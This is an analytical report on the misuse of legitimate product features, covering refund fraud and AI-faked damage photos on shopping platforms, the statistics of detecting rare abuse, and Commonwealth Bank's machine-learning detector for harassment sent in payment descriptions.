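# Anticipating the misuse of permitted AI features by ordinary-seeming users

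## What feature abuse is and why it is hard to see

Feature abuse is the harmful use of a product function that works as its makers intended. It doesn't involve breaking into the system. Shops, banks and social networks have long seen it in refunds, payment messages and referral rewards, and companies that run AI systems now see it too.

False refund claims are a clear example of feature abuse. Over three years, Adam Redmon of Austin, Texas, falsely told online retailers that his orders had never arrived, and they sent him refunds, replacement goods and store credit. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Texas Man Sentenced to Prison for Defrauding National On-line Retailers* (2022), counted at least eleven retailers and financial institutions among his victims and put his gains at more than $103,000. A federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison for mail fraud.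 The refund process worked as the retailers had designed it. Parcels do get lost, a decent shop compensates customers when they do, and a false claim can read exactly like a true one.

Permitted harm is harm done by conduct that the provider's written rules do not forbid, or that its reviewers would approve. Redmon's lies were crimes, so they count as permitted harm only because an employee looking at one claim would probably have paid it. Other cases involve no lying. *Customer abuse*, Stripe's guide for businesses that take payments through it, lists false claims of non-delivery alongside customers who keep returning everything they order. Those customers may follow the return policy exactly and still cost the shop more than they bring in.

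An ordinary-seeming user is one whose account, history and individual actions look like those of legitimate users. Redmon fits this only in part. He opened mailboxes under corporate and assumed names, falsified bank information and tried to hide his phone number, so an investigator who checked his claims could find many signs of fraud. The young buyers who hired a refund service to lie for them fit better. Some may have believed the scheme was legal, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Dearborn, Michigan man, who used fake refund scheme to defraud retailers* (2024).

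### How it differs from hacking, stolen accounts and open requests

A hacker makes software do something that its makers never meant to allow. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, drew the line in OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a catalogue of unwanted automated activity. It found that the trouble often came from "misuse of inherent valid functionality" and not from attempts to exploit unfixed vulnerabilities. An entry in a public list of attack patterns, CERT CVE's *Functionality Misuse*, has a similar definition: the attacker uses a legitimate capability, unaltered, in a way that nobody intended. (That entry also takes in design flaws that open up unauthorized data, which is nearer to hacking than to feature abuse.)

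Feature abuse is hard to detect because security tools look for crashes, malformed input and access without permission. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, part of a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that these tools struggle because the operations are typically legitimate uses of the application and produce no clear error in the code. Somebody has to understand the business to recognise the abuse.

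Feature abuse also differs from account theft. A thief who takes over an account tends to depart from the owner's past behavior, such as by using a new device or suddenly changing spending, and an identity check can lock the thief out. In feature abuse, the abuser is the account's real owner and so passes the check legitimately.

A filter can detect an openly forbidden request by its wording, as when a user asks an AI system for a fake bank email that will trick people into giving up their passwords. A false refund claim contains no such wording, and neither does a bank transfer with a cruel but carefully phrased note in its message field.

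### AI assistants, AI agents and two layers of rules

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that responds to a person's requests in conversation, for example by explaining, drafting, translating or writing code. An AI agent is a similar system that can also use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps on the person's behalf. Two layers of rules apply to both.

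One layer is the provider's usage policy, which binds people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through other companies' services. A team at Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn users, slow them down or close their accounts. Usage policies also cover agents. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) applies the company's general rules to its agent, including bans on uses such as false reviews and automated stock trading. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) addresses agentic use and cybersecurity under one heading.

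The other layer is the model's own refusals, which come largely from training. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid causing harm and to take care over helping others cause it. It generally considers direct harm worse than harm that a third party freely goes on to do. The text is part of the training process and "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

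What an AI product blocks does not always match what its usage policy forbids. Anthropic's products include automatic safeguards that block some outputs, and Anthropic tells users that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". An answer from a model does not show that the use was allowed, either. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty, but a request for 800 words on *Hamlet* reads the same whether the user means to study the essay or hand it in.

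### Harmful and forbidden are different things

The rules stop some harmful uses and some harmless ones, and permit others of both kinds. In the table, "permitted" means the same as in "permitted harm", so it includes conduct that breaks a rule but that a reviewer would allow.

| | Permitted | Forbidden, and recognizably so |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Platform: a customer orders constantly and sends nearly everything back. AI: a scammer has an assistant write a friendly reply to a stranger's post about golf. | Platform: a customer of a web-hosting company uses its machines to flood another site with traffic. AI: a user asks outright for a fake bank email to steal passwords. |
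| **Harmless** | Platform: a customer claims a refund for a parcel that really was lost. AI: a candidate gets help with a speech that she will give herself. | Platform: a couple share one login on a single-user plan. AI: a volunteer has an assistant write honest, personalized emails to a few hundred of a candidate's supporters. |

The golf example comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a "pig butchering" scam, a fraud in which the scammer first builds a friendship or romance with the victim. The scammers often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. They used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. This broke OpenAI's rules against scams, but a reviewer who saw only a pleasant remark about golf would have had no reason to object.

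The volunteer, by contrast, is breaking a rule. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow help with a speech that a person will deliver but forbid campaign messages tailored to individuals, even when a human checks each one before sending it. These rules apply to every user, official campaign or not. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason concerns the total effect of many such users and doesn't show that this volunteer's emails are harmful. A detector trained on rule violations would learn to find her but might learn nothing about the scammer.

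Two members of the abuse team at Heroku, a company that hosts web applications, doubted that a provider could close the gap by writing more rules. In *Heroku Abuse Operations*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, they said that no policy can cover every type of abuse, and that one that did would give abusers a list of ideas. They defined abuse as "unintended monetization of anything", which suits a hosting company troubled by people seeking free computing power but leaves out harassment, because nobody makes money from it.

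AI providers have written their rules broadly. OpenAI's rules prohibit "deceit" without qualification, and Anthropic's prohibit any violation of applicable law. Harm that no written rule covers is therefore harder to find for AI assistants than for shops, but it exists. For example, a person could use an assistant to overwhelm a small public office with truthful, courteous requests for information, which neither policy plainly forbids. More often, probably, a rule does cover the harm, but the request doesn't show that the user is breaking it.

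### What a detector scores

Every detector needs a unit of analysis, the thing it scores. This may be one action, one conversation, one account, a pair of people or a group. The choice can determine whether abuse is visible. One claim of a missing parcel is weak evidence of fraud, so a detector that scores each claim separately can miss a customer who makes thirty in a year.

Stripe gives shops a database query built on this idea. It counts each customer's orders and full refunds over the past 365 days, sorts customers by number of refunds, and calculates what share of all refunds went to the customers with the most. If customers with ten or more refunds a year account for most refunds but few orders, that may point to abuse. But someone who buys forty dresses and returns twenty may still be the shop's best customer, and Stripe advises shops to consider other facts too, such as how much the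 customer is worth to them over time.

The query groups orders by customer, but a shop can group them by payment card, email address or delivery address instead. This could help in a case like Redmon's, because his mailboxes and assumed names could make him look like several customers, each with a modest record. He also spread his claims widely. The $103,000 total across eleven victims averages roughly $9,400 each, or a little over $3,000 a year. No single retailer could have seen the whole pattern in its own records, however it grouped its orders.

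Larger units bring their own errors, since families share addresses and cards. The Heroku team responded by combining weak signs of different kinds. In one of their examples, an application uses a lot of processing power and network traffic, matches a known file-download program, and has "torrentz" in its name. None of these signs proves anything alone, but together they are strong evidence that someone is running a file-sharing service. When the team couldn't tell from the signs what a user was doing, they took no action and looked again if the user came back to their attention.

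The natural small unit of an AI assistant's use is the single request or conversation, which is also what the model has in front of it when it decides whether to help. The provider can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to follow the company's specific guidelines.

### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Even with the right unit, a detector runs into a problem of numbers. Four terms describe it:

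- The base rate is the true share of abusive cases among all cases examined.
- Recall is the share of truly abusive cases that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive.

Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

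Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, so the base rate is 0.01%. Its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 abusive accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged accounts are abusive, so precision is about 0.9%. If the service bans everyone flagged, it bans about 111 innocent users for each abuser. If staff instead spend ten minutes reviewing each flagged account, they need about 1,700 hours to find the 90 abusers.

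Improving the detector helps very unevenly:

| Change to the example | Abusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 accounts are abusive, not 100 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

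When abuse is rare, catching every abuser barely improves precision, the share of alarms that are real. Axelsson made this point about network intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000): under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits performance. The fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate when judging what an alarm means. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) use an example with 1,000,000 log records a day, one or two intrusions that each produce ten records, and a single security officer to handle the alarms. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 bad records would still need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

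A flag is still very informative. In the example, it raises the chance that an account is abusive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, though that is not enough to justify harsh action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the same dilemma for a population of users with few hackers, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. A service can also raise the base rate by narrowing the pool first. Suppose 5,000 accounts have unusually many refunds and 80 of the 100 abusers are among them. The same detector, run only on those accounts, flags 72 abusers and about 49 innocent users, for a precision near 60%. That figure is optimistic, because innocent people with many refunds look more like abusers than the average customer does, so the detector will probably wrongly flag them more often.

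Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the usual practice. The company sets a limit on precision or on the false positive rate, picks the lowest threshold that meets it, and then tries to improve recall within that limit. The paper notes that even the best known classifier makes thousands to millions of mistakes when a large social network runs it on every account or action. A strict threshold still catches most abusers if they score much higher than everyone else, but when abusers seem ordinary and their scores overlap with those of honest customers, a threshold strict enough to spare those customers will miss most of the abusers.

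The worked example also assumes that the total number of abusers is known to be 100. A real service doesn't know this total, because its records identify only the abusers it has caught and list the rest as good customers.

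## How refund claims are abused and detected

Only the customer knows what was in the box, so a shop that pays a false refund claim usually never learns that it was false. Shops therefore have to do much of their detection before they pay.

### Where the merchant takes the customer's word

On Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao and Pinduoduo, independent merchants sell through a platform that takes the payment and steps into disputes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, describe the path of a refund claim there:

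1. The customer reports a problem in the platform's chat, and a member of staff or a chatbot replies.
2. The merchant may ask for evidence, usually photographs of the defect.
3. Software may approve the refund automatically, for example because the item was cheap or the customer's messages contained certain keywords.
4. If the merchant refuses, the customer can take the dispute to the platform, where human reviewers handle the cases that software has not settled.
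5. The customer sends the goods back, or keeps them under a "refund-only" policy.

A merchant has to trust the evidence a customer submits with a refund claim. Automatic approval and human review both rely on it, so a human reviewer is not much better able than software to detect a convincing fake photograph.

Shops that sell directly to customers have the same problem. Sun, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, found that false claims tend to follow a few standard stories, the most common being that the parcel never came. The merchant can check part of each story:

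| Claim | What the merchant can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel never came | The carrier's record of where and when it was delivered | Whether a thief took it from the doorstep |
| The box was empty, or an item was missing | The parcel's weight, and any photographs from packing | Whether somebody opened it on the way |
| The wrong item came | Photographs from packing | Whether the item in the customer's picture came out of that box |
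| The item was broken | The customer's own photographs or video | Whether it broke before or after delivery |

Merchants can inspect returned goods before paying a refund, but many pay as soon as their warehouse scans the returned box. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which a 22-year-old allegedly took €300,000 from Amazon by sending back boxes of dirt.

### Refund services for hire

Customers who don't want to lie to a shop themselves can pay someone to do it. Sun and colleagues call this business "concession abuse as a service". A concession is a refund or replacement that a shop grants to settle a complaint. The customer places an order and passes on the details, and the service provider talks the shop into a refund. Providers typically charged 15% to 30% of the order's value, with a minimum of $30 to $50.

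The researchers collected about 559,000 discussion threads from four online forums where people trade in scams and hacking tools. They took one forum's threads from a leaked database and copied the public pages of the others. They drew 1,000 threads at random from each forum and labelled them by hand as advertisements for refund services, requests to buy them, discussion and support, or unrelated. They then trained a classifier on the word frequencies in the labelled threads and ran it on the whole collection. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88.

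The classifier put about 57,000 threads, or 10%, in the three categories about refund abuse. The team counted 2,251 service providers in these threads. Fewer than half of the providers named the shops they worked on, but those that did named 264 shops in total. These figures measure the supply of refund services and don't show how many claims the providers made. An advertisement naming a shop also doesn't prove that the provider ever got money out of it.

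To estimate how much money was involved, the team joined a group that a well-known provider ran on the messaging service Telegram. Over three and a half months, its 1,076 members posted 227 screenshots of refund confirmations. Only 85 showed an amount, and these totaled $81,159, an average of about $955. The true total was probably much higher, since most screenshots didn't show the amount and not every customer posts one. Screenshots can be faked, but two large American merchants confirmed several of the refunds, including one for $374.30.

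The provider behind the $81,159 figure ranked in the top 1% of its forum for reputation, and most of the 2,251 providers presumably did far less business. Multiplying the two numbers would therefore give a total, about $183 million, that is close to meaningless.

Refund services want accounts that look like those of loyal customers, with many past orders and few refunds. Some of these accounts are stolen. About a quarter of the forum members involved in refund abuse also took part in threads about stolen login details. The study therefore covers account theft as well as feature abuse.

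### Fingerprints and defenses

Sun and colleagues also read 1,000 threads about successful scams and 1,000 about failed ones. Claims failed when the goods were expensive enough to trigger an investigation, when the account had a record of earlier claims, when the shop asked for proof that was hard to forge, or when the scammer would have had to show up in person. The team based its proposed fingerprints, signs that a claim might be false, largely on these failures.

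A shop can check an account's history for signs of refund abuse, including how often the customer asks for refunds, especially without returning anything, how recent the requests are, and whether the customer has asked more than once on the same order. A new account with few orders deserves a closer look, as does one linked to an account the shop closed for abuse. Other signs point to a stolen account, such as a login from an unfamiliar place, or a refund to a gift card that is quickly spent on goods shipped to a new address.

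An honest-looking owner who makes a first false claim shows none of these signs. Proposals that give the merchant its own evidence are more useful in such cases. Staff can photograph goods as they pack them. They can keep full notes of each customer conversation, so that a caller can't invent a promise from a previous employee. They can also check whether a supposed proof has already appeared in another claim.

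Some defenses put a burden on honest customers, so the researchers asked 236 North American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, how they would feel about them:

| Defense | Did not mind | Would keep buying from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before a change of delivery address | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Separate parcels for expensive goods | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Investigation before a refund on expensive goods | 93.2% | 90.2% |
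| Returning expensive goods in person | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| Extra proof from customers who keep the goods | 75.4% | 68.6% |

Shoppers least liked being asked for extra proof, the defense that most directly targets claims backed only by the customer's word. Some found it inconvenient, some said it is hard to prove that a parcel never arrived, and some felt the shop was questioning their honesty.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and demands proof for all of them. If the 900 honest claimants behaved as the respondents predicted, about 283 would stop buying there, nearly three for every false claimant. The real loss would likely be smaller, because people threaten to leave shops more often than they actually leave. The estimate is still a reason to ask for proof only on expensive goods or from accounts with many earlier claims. About a quarter of the respondents who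 minded giving proof said they would still do it for valuable goods.

Nobody has shown how well these defenses work. The merchants the team spoke to were reluctant to share data on real attacks, so the evidence that a given defense stops fraud comes mostly from scammers complaining to each other.

### AI-made photographs and the cost of proof

In 2021 Sun and colleagues could recommend a video of the product beside a handwritten reference number as proof that was hard to forge. Image generators have since made false evidence much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had handled refunds for merchants and 13 who had done so for platforms (29 people in all, because one had done both). They sorted the threats into four stages:

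- Before shipment, organized groups use many accounts to collect discounts, sometimes keeping a few cheap items and returning the rest of the order.
- During the dispute, customers submit AI-made pictures of damage or forged messages in which the merchant seems to agree to a refund.
- During the return, customers send back a different item, often after the platform has already paid them.
- Throughout the conversation, customers threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators, or take a private payment and then claim a second refund on the platform.

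The pictures submitted in the disputes showed mold on a durian, cracks along the edge of a shoe and a plastic phone case snapped in two. One merchant found that a customer had used the same doctored photograph to claim refunds from four shops at once. Faking damage used to take some skill with editing software, but now a customer can describe the damage to an AI image generator. AI agents that also file the claim would reduce the effort further.

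Merchants check whether the material could be damaged in the way the photo shows. The seller of the phone case doubted that soft plastic would break neatly down the middle. Others ask for more angles or a video, search the web for earlier copies of the photo, check the data that a camera stores in the file, or post the photo in a group chat for other merchants to judge.

All of these checks can fail. Chat software can remove a photo's camera data, and a web search won't find a newly generated picture. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people told AI images from real ones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several interviewees still trusted requests for video, but customers often refuse, and the merchant can't force them to send one. Video generators are also improving.

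Offering an exchange or a return instead of cash seems to work better, because some false claimants want only the money and refuse. This test is weak for food, though, because an honest customer wouldn't want to mail back a moldy durian either.

The larger obstacle is that checking often costs more than it saves. A merchant gains from contesting a claim only if

chance of winning × value of the refund > cost of contesting it

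A merchant with a 25% chance of winning back 20 yuan (about $3) should spend no more than 5 yuan trying, which buys a few minutes of somebody's time. A fruit seller in the study earned about 1 yuan on each order and said reporting a single customer to the market regulator would cost too much in labor. Another merchant kept surveillance footage of every shipment to win disputes. Merchants also feared bad reviews, which could cost them more than several sales. One advised simply paying a customer who wanted ten yuan.

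Each of these decisions makes sense for the merchant, but contesting a claim also benefits others. A customer whom one shop exposes may stop making false claims at many other shops. When a claim goes uncontested, nobody reliably learns whether it was false, so nobody can use it to train a better detector. Merchants can see only a customer's record in their own shop. Platforms can see much more, but their staff said they had no time to analyze individual cases and no reward for finding fraud.

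The study documents well how staff decide refund claims, but its interviews can't establish how common AI-made evidence is. Zhang and colleagues took no measurements and spoke to no attackers, and merchants can't describe fakes they didn't detect.

### What became of refund-only policies

Refunds without return made AI-generated photographs especially profitable, because no one would inspect the goods. Pinduoduo introduced the policy for perishable goods in 2021, and by 2023 it was normal across the industry for all kinds of products, according to TechNode's *China’s e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025). The policy's purpose was reasonable, since it gave customers quick redress against false advertising and shoddy goods, and nobody had to pay to ship spoiled food back.

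Under refund-only policies, platforms could grant refunds without the merchant's consent, and the merchant then lost both the goods and the money. Caixin's *In Depth* (2024) described many scams that exploited these policies and return-shipping insurance, which sellers were mostly powerless to stop. In July 2024 hundreds of people protested at an office of Temu, which belongs to Pinduoduo's parent company.

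In April 2025, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou all asked for public comment on new refund rules, Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported. Under these rules, merchants handle refund requests after delivery, according to Fan's *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (2025). The government had pressed for the change. Inside Retail's *Chinese e-commerce platforms to end refund-without-returns amid weak economy* (2025) cited two unnamed people who said officials had met the platforms and concluded that refunds without returns must end by July.

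China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Cyberspace Administration then issued binding rules for online marketplaces, the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), which took effect on February 1, 2026. Article 27 bars platforms from using their rules to force merchants to bear the cost of refunds when customers keep the goods. Article 21, which is more unusual, requires a platform that lightens one side's burden of proof to take steps to identify, prevent and deal with people who abuse the lighter burden. Under Article 19, a customer or merchant who appeals a penalty that only software has reviewed can insist on a human decision.

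Merchants and customers can still agree on refunds without return, as Dao Insights noted, and in June 2026 Zhang and colleagues still listed refund-only options at Taobao, JD.com and Douyin. A platform worker told them that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan were "basically directly approved" and that the platform treated the cost as an internal loss. Article 27 protects merchants, so it would not forbid a platform from covering refunds with its own money. Other interviewees said platforms still made merchants pay, though some of those accounts may predate the measures.

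The reform changed who decides refund claims and who pays for them. It did not make a photograph of a moldy durian easier to check, and it made it easier for dishonest merchants to refuse refunds to honest customers.

### How large are the losses?

The best-known American figure is that 9% of all returns are fraudulent. It comes from *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), a report by the National Retail Federation, the trade association of American retailers, and Happy Returns, a UPS company that handles returns for online shops. They surveyed 358 e-commerce professionals at merchants with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The 9% is the average of respondents' rough estimates for their own companies, counting only companies that track fraudulent returns.

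The 9% figure is an average of estimates by people who can't see all the fraud. They may miss false claims that succeeded, and they may count some honest customers as cheats. The survey also left out small shops. *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) reported that fraud costs retailers $76.5 billion a year, which is 9% of the $849.9 billion that the federation projected for all returns. This calculation assumes that fraudulent returns are worth as much as other returns, that small shops have the same rate of fraud as large ones, and that the retailer loses the full price each time.

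Both organizations have an interest in a high figure. Happy Returns checks returned items and was testing an AI tool to flag fraudulent ones. Retailers can point to fraud to justify return fees, and 29% of those that charge them ranked fraud among their top two reasons.

The same report includes a survey of 2,006 people who had returned an online purchase, which allows a rough check of the 9% figure. Between 18% and 21% admitted to each of four kinds of fraud in the past year: sending an empty box, sending a decoy, tampering with a label, and sending back fewer items than they claimed. Shoppers made about 6.5 online returns a year. If everyone who admitted to a kind of fraud did it once, between 3% and 12% of returns were fraudulent, depending on how often a single return involved several kinds. This is consistent with the 9% figure but hardly confirms it. Online surveys also attract careless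 answers. When Sun and colleagues piloted their survey on a broader group of Mechanical Turk workers, 60% of the responses were illogical or seemed rushed.

Most of this fraud may come from individuals rather than organized services. Happy Returns traced nearly one in five fraudulent orders in its 2026 data to organized networks (NRF, 2026). The networks' true share could be even lower, because groups that repeat a method are easier to catch than a person who lies once.

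Transaction records avoid some of the problems with opinions, but somebody still has to decide what counts as fraud. *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026) reports that ReBound Returns, a British returns company, examined one million returned orders and found £29 million of "potentially fraudulent" returns over 11 months. The headline describes this amount as losses from fraud, although the returns were only potentially fraudulent. The figure also averages £29 across all one million returned orders, so the company must have flagged a large share of them unless the orders were expensive.

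Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* gives a very different picture of the United States, putting fraud at only 2% of returns, worth $14 billion, and abuse at 12%, worth $86 billion. The estimates draw on transactions from Appriss's clients, covering 250 million customer identifiers, a survey of 1,020 shoppers, and published industry data. Appriss sells software for controlling returns, including a system that warns frequent returners before refusing their returns.

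By abuse, Appriss means "excessive but legitimate returns". This is permitted harm in almost pure form, and the size of the estimate depends on where the company draws the line:

| Behavior | NRF and Happy Returns | Appriss Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Sending back an empty box | Fraud, inside the 9% | Fraud, inside the 2% |
| Wearing a dress once and returning it | Abuse, outside the 9% | Can count toward the 12% |
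| Buying two sizes and returning one | Normal shopping if within the policy | Can count toward the 12% |

The report gives no cut-off for "excessive". Suppose a shop takes back $10 million of goods a year, of which $3 million comes from customers who return more than half of what they buy and $1 million from those who return more than 80%. Abuse makes up 30% of returns if the cut-off is half, but 10% if it is 80%. A company that sells anti-abuse tools has reason to prefer the lower cut-off.

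The factor of six also depends on the low 2% figure for fraud. If fraud were 9% of returns, as the federation's retailers estimated, abuse at 12% would be only a third larger. Some of the gap between 2% and 9% may be real, because Appriss's figures include many purchases made in stores, while the federation surveyed people who work in e-commerce.

The $86 billion in abusive returns is the value of goods that shops got back. Appriss estimates elsewhere in its report that handling a return costs 30% of an item's price. On that basis, abusive returns cost shops about $26 billion, plus any value the goods lost through wear. A fraudulent return can cost the shop the full value of the item. If all $14 billion of fraud was lost this way, abuse cost a little under twice as much as fraud.

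## How a payment message field became a channel for harassment

Customers of Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest retail bank, harassed people through the messages attached to tiny payments. Every transfer was valid and the bank lost no money, so it didn't have the financial reason to investigate that a shop has after paying a false refund claim.

### A message the recipient couldn't avoid

Australia's New Payments Platform, introduced in 2018, moves money between accounts in real time. A sender can attach a description of up to 280 characters and can address the payment to a phone number or email address instead of an account number. These features made banking easier, but they also let anyone who knew a person's phone number put a message on that person's bank statement.

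One man needed no technical skill to send his former partner a few hundred payments with threats in the descriptions, using the ordinary banking app. She had already moved house and blocked his number and social media accounts. A customer advocate at Commonwealth Bank recalled in the bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) that the payments cost him about $2.38 in total, enough for 238 messages at one cent each.

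Payment descriptions also last longer than most messages. In *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning*, Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues (2023) point out that the descriptions can appear on printed statements, and that a victim applying for a loan may have to reread them and show them to a stranger. The team works at the bank and built the detector it now uses.

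The bank began its investigation after noticing disturbing messages in the account of a customer who was experiencing domestic violence. Within three months, it found more than 8,000 customers who had received several small deposits, often under $1, with potentially abusive descriptions. Commonwealth Bank (2020) said people of all genders sent and received these messages, which ranged from jokes with swear words to serious threats. The 8,000 therefore include many people who were not being harassed.

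In June 2020 the bank changed its acceptable use policy to forbid using its digital services to stalk, harass or intimidate anyone. It could then refuse a payment or close an account for that reason. Other lenders have been slower. Martin reported in October 2026, in *Customer-owned banks move to stop products being used for abuse*, that 23 customer-owned lenders were rewriting their terms. Such terms give a bank clear grounds to act, but the bank still has to find the abuse.

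### What the word filter missed

The bank's first tool was a filter that stopped payments with offensive words in the description. It blocked about 106,000 payments between May and July 2021, but a sender could keep rewording a blocked message until a version passed. David Cohen, then the bank's deputy chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that the filter was "quite easy" to get around, according to iTnews' *CBA turns to machine learning to combat abusive messaging*. Senders misspelled words or replaced letters with symbols. The word "unblock" often appeared in abusive payments, presumably because senders wanted their victims to unblock them elsewhere, and they soon learned to break it up with punctuation.

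A longer word list can catch some of these spellings, but not a threat made of harmless words. One sender told a woman that she had looked beautiful in her purple jumper at the train station that morning. This would be a compliment from a husband, but a woman who has moved house to escape the sender would learn from it that he has found her.

Most of what a filter stops may be much less serious. Banking Day reported in 2021 that Westpac, another large Australian bank, had blocked 24,000 payments by 19,000 customers. That is about 1.3 payments per customer, which looks more like people swearing once and then rewording than like sustained harassment. Westpac also sent warning letters, or suspended or cancelled accounts, more than 800 times.

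### Why the pair is the unit of analysis

Leontjeva and colleagues had to decide whether their detector should score single payments, customers or pairs of people. Their example of a message that is impossible to judge on its own is "I love you", which could come from a partner or a stalker. The meaning is much clearer if the sender repeats it every five minutes and the recipient has asked him to stop.

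Scoring all of a customer's messages together supplies more messages but mixes in irrelevant ones. Suppose a man makes 60 payments in a month. Fifty go to his landlord, his friends and his football club, and ten carry menacing messages to his former partner. Only a sixth of his messages are menacing, so averaging them makes him look fairly normal. Adding up the offensive language instead could give someone who trades rude jokes with a dozen friends a higher total than the harasser. Grouping payments by sender and recipient puts the ten menacing messages together and leaves out the other 50.

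Each pair is a sender and a recipient, so payments from Alex to Sam form one pair and payments from Sam to Alex form another. A man who harasses both his ex-wife and his child appears in two abusive pairs.

This reasoning is convincing, but the team didn't test it by building detectors for single payments and for customers for comparison. Using the pair also has weaknesses. The researchers identified people by account number, so an abuser who switches accounts probably starts with no history. They also looked at only one month at a time, so threats sent every six weeks would never form a pattern. The team listed a longer history among its planned improvements.

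### How the detector works

The detector turns a month of payments into one score for each pair:

1. It measures every payment. Some measurements concern the transfer itself, such as its amount and date. Others concern the form of the text, such as its length, capital letters and punctuation. Three existing language tools then rate the meaning: one scores seven kinds of toxicity, including threats and insults, another scores emotions such as anger and fear, and the last rates how positive or negative the words are.
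2. It combines the measurements for all payments from one person to another. It adds up the toxicity scores, so many mildly nasty messages can count as much as a few terrible ones. It averages the emotion scores and the amounts, and keeps the highest sentiment scores. It also counts the payments, the days on which they arrived and the most sent in one day.
3. It calculates the same features for payments in the opposite direction. The team expected this to help because victims often avoid replying to an abuser.
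4. A random forest classifies the pair as highly abusive or not. This is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, whose results the program combines.
5. Specialists in customer vulnerability read the messages of the highest-scoring pairs and decide what to do.

The team trained the forest on 1,039 pairs from July 2021 to January 2022. Domestic violence experts labelled 283 of them highly abusive, using a definition that covered repeated degrading comments, threats of violence or self-harm, distress to a minor and unwanted sexual requests. The experts' agreement score was 87%, so even they sometimes disagreed.

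The other 756 pairs included a random selection of normal ones. The researchers also deliberately added harmless pairs who used payments to chat or send each other song lyrics. Without these, the random forest might have learned to treat long descriptions as a sign of abuse.

To test the detector, the team split the labelled pairs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until it had tested on every part. It repeated this with different sets of features:

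| Features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts, timing and number of payments | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Form of the text | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| Toxicity, emotion and sentiment | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| All of the above | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| All of the above, and the replies | 67.8% | 73.8% |

The detector in the first row used only amounts, timing and counts, with no message text, but still found two-thirds of the abusive pairs. Flagging pairs at random would have given a precision of about 27%. Adding the replies raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points, or about two of the 283 abusive pairs, which could easily be chance.

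### What 35 abusive pairs out of 50 can show

In the test data, 27% of the pairs were abusive. The team says the share in a real month is below 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. The precision and recall in the last row imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 13% of the innocent pairs. At that rate, a million real pairs would produce about 130,000 false alarms and at most four correct flags. The false positive rate in real use is surely lower, because the team filled its test data with unusually difficult innocent pairs, but it would have to be thousands of times lower before the bank could act on every flag.

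The bank therefore ranks the pairs and has its specialists start at the top. In a trial on payments from February 2022, they reviewed the 50 highest-scoring pairs and found 35 highly abusive. That is a precision of 70%, while picking pairs at random would almost never find one. All of the top 25 were highly abusive, which leaves ten among the next 25.

Recall is unknown because nobody checked the pairs below rank 50. The review found 35 highly abusive pairs, which would be 35% of the total if the month contained 100 and 3.5% if it contained 1,000. Precision would be 70% in either case. Two in five pairs in the lower half of the list were abusive, which suggests that there were more to find below rank 50.

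The 73.8% recall in the earlier test doesn't settle this because it covers only the pairs in the bank's labelled data, so it doesn't account for any kind of abuse missing from that data. Reading a random sample of the remaining pairs wouldn't help much either. At a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of 10,000 pairs would most likely contain no abuse.

Precision was the more urgent problem for the specialists. They could handle only a limited number of cases a month, and a mistake could be dangerous, since ignoring a threat leaves the victim exposed and a clumsy warning might provoke the sender.

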